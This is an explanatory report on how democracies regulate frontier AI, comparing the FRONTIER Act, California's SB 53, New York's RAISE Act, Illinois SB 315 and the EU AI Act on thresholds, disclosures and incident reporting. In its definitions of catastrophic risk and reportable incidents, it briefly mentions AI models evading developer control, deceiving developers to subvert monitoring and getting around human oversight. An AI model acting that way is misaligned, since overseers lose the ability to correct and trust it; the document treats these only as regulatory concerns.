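# How democracies can regulate frontier AI development: rules, agencies and limits on state power

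## What a regulator of frontier AI has to do, and where the law stands

Frontier AI regulation is the laws, agencies and procedures that governments use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. People use them to write software, research medical and legal questions, and produce a growing share of what other people read. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. A democratic government therefore has to reduce the risk of mass harm without gaining control over what its citizens can read and say.

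### From training to public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. Laws usually identify one by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and a common threshold is 10^26. Training starts with a network of many billions of numbers that encode nothing useful. The developer has the network predict the next piece of text or code, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who holds them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

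A rule can apply at several points along this path. The earliest is the training run, which occupies a large data center for weeks or months. The main federal bill in the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, even if no finished model exists yet. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. The next point is the model's weights, which a competitor or a foreign government may want to steal. The bill would require developers to report any such theft as a critical safety incident.

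Developers use new models inside the company, often for programming and research, before any customer sees them. A rule that applies only from release doesn't cover this internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to this gap in a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

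A company can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can sell access over the internet, keeping the weights and the ability to switch the service off, or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. The FRONTIER Act uses one word, "deploy", for making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so an independent tester can examine it without triggering the duties that come with release. If a developer later adds a feature, opens the model to fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or publishes the weights, the change may be large enough to require a new risk assessment.

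### The harms that frontier laws address

Biased hiring software, deepfakes and the effect of chatbots on children are mostly the business of other statutes. Frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk, and the bar is high. In the FRONTIER Act the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

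- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a "single incident," ten thousand small frauds do not together count as a catastrophe, and neither does a slow decline in the quality of public information. This limit is an advantage for free expression, though some will see it as a gap in the law, because an official who wanted to suppress misinformation could not use the definition to do it.

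The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk in law, and whoever assesses a model must work out what it provides beyond a library and a search engine, which is hard to measure. The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government deserves more suspicion. Under it, an intelligence agency or a military command could lawfully run the same model, with the same possible casualties, without creating a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

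### Why the job is hard

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, because they train them, test them and see them fail, while the government mostly sees what developers hand over. The FRONTIER Act would let developers set the risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks, which are their published accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements that those thresholds must meet. It is doubtful whether the government has the people for this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Matt Schruers, who heads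 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure.

Butler and Schruers disagree about most of AI policy, but both objections rest on the lack of a settled test for whether a model is safe enough. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody can yet estimate those quantities for a frontier model with much confidence.

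Rulemaking is also slow. If the FRONTIER Act had become law on the day it was introduced, officials would have had until January 2027 to write the main regulations, and large developers until July 2027 to publish their frameworks. The leading companies have released several generations of models in less time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticized a proposal to hold back state law for three years, telling the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Lawmakers can write vaguer rules that last longer, but these give officials more discretion, which is a problem where the state might abuse it.

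The third difficulty is that a language model produces sentences, so a rule about dangerous outputs is in practice a list of things the model may not tell its users. A drug regulator doesn't have this problem, because it can keep a pill off the market without restricting anyone's speech. An official who can decide which answers about viruses are too dangerous has some of the tools needed to make the same decision about answers on elections.

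### What a democracy adds

Democratic regulation of frontier AI has to do more than lower the risk, which a government could do by giving companies private instructions and punishing those that refuse. Officials must publish the rules in advance and give reasons that companies and citizens can contest before judges independent of those officials. Elected legislators oversee how officials use their powers and can revoke them. The right to free expression limits what any of them may order.

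Every regulation under the FRONTIER Act would go through notice and comment, the ordinary American process in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, and explains its final choice. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists the checks on that power: each order must state its basis, the developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, federal courts can review it, and Congress receives a copy.

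Federal practice in 2026, by contrast, was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Trahan (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). She was promoting her own bill, but the federal campaign against state AI laws partly supports her description. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override those laws over the past year came through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to displace state law.

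### The law in December 2026

Binding rules for frontier developers exist in the European Union and in a few American states. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 |
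| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 |
| United States, executive | White House accord with six technology companies, September 2026 | Voluntary |
| United States, Congress | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced; neither chamber has passed it |

The three state laws have much in common, and federal drafters have copied from them. Only the Illinois law requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Similar efforts in other states have failed. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate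 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

### The FRONTIER Act after the November elections

The bill grew out of a much larger discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 with a request for criticism (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Besides frontier models, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Its most criticized clause would have preempted, or displaced, state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it.

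The sponsors then cut the preemption back to the catastrophic-risk matters that the federal bill covers, and left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states. That change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, according to Lori Trahan's office. But the narrower clause has no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that it would bind the states immediately and permanently, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up.

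Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, making three Republicans and three Democrats in all. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill that day to two committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space and Technology. Trahan pressed Energy and Commerce to take it up in September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House soon left to campaign. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

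Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A federal frontier AI law still needs Republican votes and, in all likelihood, Trump's signature, because Democrats have neither the 60 votes required to end debate on most Senate bills nor the two thirds of each chamber required to override a veto.

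On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people, and submit that work to audits. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

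Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Russian newspaper may have the wrong bill, because it describes a standards center with $100 million a year, which Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act does not include and which may belong to the June draft. Any bill that has not passed by that date lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Of the three speakers at the December panel, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

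### Overdue, or a brake on innovation

The bill's sponsors, EPIC, many state legislators and, judging by polls, most of the public think binding rules are overdue. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Industry leaders have moved in the same direction. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, though this doesn't commit any of them to a particular statute.

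This camp disagrees over whether the FRONTIER Act goes far enough. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress has created a safety agency.

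The White House and much of the technology industry are on the other side. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and his administration asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its legislative framework. CCIA wants a single national rulebook, and Schruers argues that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small companies. CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and it rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Legislatures enacted 131 of these in 2025 alone, but only a few state laws deal with frontier models, so the estimate is weak evidence about what frontier rules would cost.

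The charge that regulation entrenches large companies does not depend on such estimates. Large companies can absorb the fixed cost of lawyers, auditors and safety staff, while a newcomer may not be able to, so the leading firms might welcome rules that look like a burden on them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of supporting regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. The sponsors' answer is to exempt small companies from the heavier duties. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, supporters of the bill argue that tying those duties to very large spending on AI lets "smaller innovators" keep building. This protects small startups, but one that grows large enough to compete with OpenAI or Google would take on the same duties without their years of practice in meeting them.

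## Who is covered: thresholds of computing power, money and capability

A frontier AI law has to define which companies it covers, and legislators want to cover only the few at the frontier. A list of names would soon be out of date, so drafters look for something measurable that only the leading developers have. Most have chosen the computing power used to train a model, the developer's money, or both. They are more concerned about what a model can do, but that is much harder to write into a statute.

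### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, using a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the individual weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N includes only the active ones.

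Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and puts heavier duties on its provider, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This model used about seven times that much, which is still below the 10^26 threshold in American laws. If the developer then spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers, the total rises to 1.12 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so the model would cross the American threshold. It would stay below the threshold if the law counted only the first phase of training.

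This counting rule matters more than it used to. When governments first wrote compute thresholds, the usual assumption was that pretraining, the first phase, took about 99 percent of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that later training had grown to between 10 and 20 percent, and many observers expected that share to keep growing.

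The rules don't fully settle how to count computing power. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, it isn't obvious whether the wasted operations count. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts the computing power used to generate such data, while the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention it. A company whose total is about 9.5 × 10^25 operations has an incentive to choose a counting method that keeps it below 10^26.

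Compute became the favored measure because regulators can track the resources that large training runs require and can use "scaling laws", the regular relationships between a model's inputs and its performance, to predict roughly what a run will produce (Caputo 2025). Caputo also saw growing evidence that the era of ever larger pretraining was ending, which would make these predictions less reliable. Even so, a compute threshold can still single out the largest training runs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in August 2026 that only those runs reach 10^26 operations (*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, 2026).

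### Adding a test of money

As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will in time cover companies that aren't considered frontier developers. SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed, faced this objection in 2024. Its drafters responded by limiting the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

SB 53, which California enacted, uses revenue to determine which developers have heavier duties. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The June draft of the federal bill also used a $500 million revenue test, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes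 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

By July the sponsors had replaced it with two tiers. To fall in either, a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, which cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. The spending test counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Companies must check whether they meet the tests on the first day of every month, and each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

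Other proposals use different sums. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an either/or test. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act bases its threshold on the model's cost and the income from it.

| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the company's money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | Over 10^25 operations | None |
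| California SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
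| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training AI models in the past year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from that system in the prior year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample clause | None | Over $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last or current calendar year |

A start-up that has trained the model in the example might have spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years, including $700 million in the last year, of which $300 million went on training runs. Its customers might have paid it $40 million in total. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would meet the spending test for a large developer but not the revenue test, so it would stay in the lowest tier, as it would in California. Anthropic's framework would not cover it, while ARI's blueprint would cover it in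 full. If the start-up then earned another $15 million, and none of its earlier revenue dropped out of the 36-month window, it would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act on the first of the following month. Once the law's first-year grace period had passed, it would have 90 days to comply.

A big laboratory with $30 billion of revenue and $45 billion of AI spending over the same period would be a very large developer even if the federal thresholds were raised or lowered by half. The exact numbers matter for companies like the start-up.

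The revenue test is the weakest part of the federal design. A developer that spent $20 billion, used its models only inside the company and sold almost nothing would sit in the lowest tier with the start-up. The bill requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, yet a company could avoid that duty by having no customers. Low revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can't afford much compliance work, but not when it has billions to spend. Anthropic's version avoids this problem by covering companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

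Counting affiliates should at least stop a rich parent company from avoiding coverage by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no income. But the U.S. House bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error. A court might disregard it, but it would be easy to fix.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

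Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test. They accept that laws often have to rely on proxies, but they think training compute has become a bad one. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models by reasoning at length before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover.

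Their second argument is that some of the danger lies outside any particular model. A rival government might steal an unpublished training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model for misbehavior, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Two models that are each tolerable alone could also be dangerous together, if one is a capable agent without biological knowledge and the other has the knowledge but little ability to act. Rules that apply only to models above a certain size do not cover any of these risks.

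American law regulates some industries by product and others by company. Drug regulators approve individual products, because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Financial regulators supervise whole banks, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue persuasively that frontier AI is closer to banking. A developer can change a model's tools, safeguards and instructions every week without training a new one, and under a model-by-model law each change raises the question of whether it is now a different model. That question matters much less if the duties belong to the company.

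A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. The paper argues that courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that a sham would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. A second objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss them. The paper admits that it has no very good answer to this.

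Another problem with their sample clause is that it counts spending on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of human-like performance across many kinds of intellectual task. An aim is at least as open to dispute as a count of operations. A law that regulates companies still has to specify what a covered company does. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get permission to operate from Congress, and smaller ones to get it from a new authority. But it does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out.

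SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a company once it trains a big enough model, but many of the resulting duties apply to the company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this sort of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The hybrid leaves out a company that spends at frontier scale without training any single model above 10^26 operations, perhaps by running hundreds of smaller models together. Such a company would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act.

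### Ways under the line

More efficient training is the most direct threat to a compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, a reasoning model whose results in mathematics and coding were close to o1's. A law that relied on the 10^26 threshold would have missed it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, so a threshold based on the cost of a single model would have missed it too. A threshold based on the company's total spending would also count failed experiments, staff and hardware, so it is more likely to cover such a developer.

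Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, lowers the cost further. DeepSeek published several distilled versions of R1, and the one with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini on a range of benchmarks. A model of that size would need more than 50 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^25 operations. The New York legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. That would cover a serious commercial effort but not a cheap one. Defenders of the thresholds usually argue that somebody has to build the stronger model first and that its developer will probably be covered, but this argument fails if that developer is abroad or ignores the law.

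When a model's weights are published, it can be unclear who counts as the developer. A university might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it for a few thousand dollars. The FRONTIER Act's total includes "the original training run", so on one reading the university has now trained a frontier model and owes the lowest tier's duties. On another reading, only the small amount of computing it added counts. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 are clearer. As a rule, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Tests based on money exempt most people who download weights, which spares researchers but also leaves out malicious users. The AI Kill Switch Act's test may also miss a company that gives its model away, because the company may earn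 nothing from it.

Training compute does not include the computing power that a model uses when it runs. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the example model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations on a thousand-token answer and 8 × 10^17 if it reasons for a million tokens first. The extra reasoning may let it solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in an October 2024 lecture that this kind of reasoning was comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. His employer introduced the method, and the figure should not be taken as a measurement, but even a much smaller gain would make training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act's spending test does little to account for this, because its definition of AI spending excludes the cost of running models for customers.

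A law could also define who is covered directly by what their models can do. ARI wants the regulator to adopt a workable capability-based definition eventually, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. But if discovering that its model was dangerous brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to test for danger. A model's abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the rules already need to apply. And a capability definition gives officials more discretion than a count of operations or dollars, which they could use against a company because of what its models write about the government. Capability works better as an additional test, to cover a model that falls below the size threshold but that evidence shows to be dangerous.

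### Who may move a threshold

Any number in a statute will become outdated, so most of these laws provide for someone to review it. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

The FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The office must review them at least every two years and publish its reasons, and an increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The ban on lowering thresholds is hard to reconcile with the Act's criteria, which direct the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances can make smaller models dangerous. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated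 in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using 1.25 × 10^25. An Under Secretary who concluded that such models were dangerous could only ask Congress to act.

The European Commission has much wider powers. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block, normally within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A provider whose model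 is above the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risk, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Europe's system would deal better with another model like R1. But it also lets the Commission pick out an individual model partly because many people use it, and that power would attract a government that wanted influence over a popular source of information. Under the American limit, no official can extend the law to a small company or an irritating critic by changing a number. It seems right that widening the regulator's reach should need a vote, but Congress would have to pass a new law each time the danger moved down to smaller models. Letting the regulator lower the threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing unless Congress confirmed it, would be better than either system.

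## What developers must disclose and report

Most of what these laws require from the developers they cover is information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a safety framework, report on each model they release, tell the state confidentially about risks from internal use, and report serious incidents. It gives no official the power to reject a model. SB 53 became a template for other states, and much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats it word for word. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties are in section 4.

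European duties come from the AI Act and a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

### The published framework

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it considers the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside testers, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

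A developer might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its framework would describe how it tests for that ability and what safeguards it applies if a model reaches the threshold. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

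New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same topics, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" those topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical, though a New York court might treat the extra words as meaningful. Illinois's framework and audit duties start later, in January 2028, a year after the rest of its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all of them.

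In Europe, developers send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the American definitions of catastrophic risk, and it is the closest of the four to ordinary speech. An official who can question a company's plan for limiting manipulation has some influence over how its models discuss politics.

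### The report at each release

Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card, the technical report that most of them already publish with a new model. Since the report may appear at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no time to object before release.

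The U.S. House bill would require the risk assessments from every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. But it refers to assessments made under the developer's framework, and companies in the lowest tier don't have to write a framework. The current draft would probably let them leave that part of the report almost empty.

The laws also differ on false statements. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, which would cover blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. The federal FRONTIER Act bans only statements in the release report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, so it would not cover a chief executive who misled the public on television. Both excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. The federal ban is easier to defend as a limit on speech (a later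 section discusses the constitutional question).

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the three states, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years, but no official automatically receives it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This seems better, because someone outside the company could then check whether it had labeled an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

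### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules, but the regulator must agree to any alternative schedule.

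An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the changes legislators made to meet opposition. There is a good case for confidentiality, since a detailed account of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone repeat it. But the public then depends on officials to notice a problem and act on it.

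New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A large developer without a current statement may not develop or operate a frontier model.

### Reporting incidents

All four American texts define a critical safety incident by the same four categories:

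- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

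The state laws count theft of weights and loss of control as reportable incidents only when they cause death or bodily injury. California's legislators added that condition late, in the same round of changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. As a result, a developer whose weights are stolen has no duty under this category to tell California until somebody is hurt, and by then it may be too late to stop the thief from copying them. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition.

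The deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. California allows 15 days from discovery. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls that state's 72-hour limit a marked departure. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also allow 72 hours. In all three, the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its own investigation to end.

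| Law | What developers disclose | Main deadlines | Who receives it | Redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | Report by release; summaries every 3 months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Developer explains them and keeps the original 5 years | $1 million per violation |
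| New York RAISE Act | As California, plus ownership | As California, but incidents in 72 hours | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | As California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus audit report | As New York; framework and audit from 2028 | Public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | As California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
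| EU AI Act and Code | Framework, model report, summary of training data, serious incidents | Model report normally by release; first incident report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office; some summaries public | AI Office normally sees unredacted versions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | As Illinois | As New York; framework a year after enactment | Public; Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Under Secretary receives the original | $1 million per violation per day |

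The Illinois penalty figures come from Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late would risk up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $1 million in California. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million.

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty section covers only large developers. New York's penalty section has the same limit. A start-up that hid a serious incident might therefore face no fine under either law.

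### Whistleblowers

Incident reports depend on companies being willing to recognize incidents, so employees need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

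The weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off the monitoring doesn't qualify. California's general labor law may protect that engineer for reporting a violation of law, but some serious dangers don't break any law. Legislators also removed contractors from the definition, although outside testers may be among the first to see a dangerous result.

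Illinois uses the same narrow definition, and its whistleblower duties begin in January 2027. New York's final Act has no whistleblower section, and section 4 of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provision, although the bill would let the public report incidents confidentially. The European Union's broader whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

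### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

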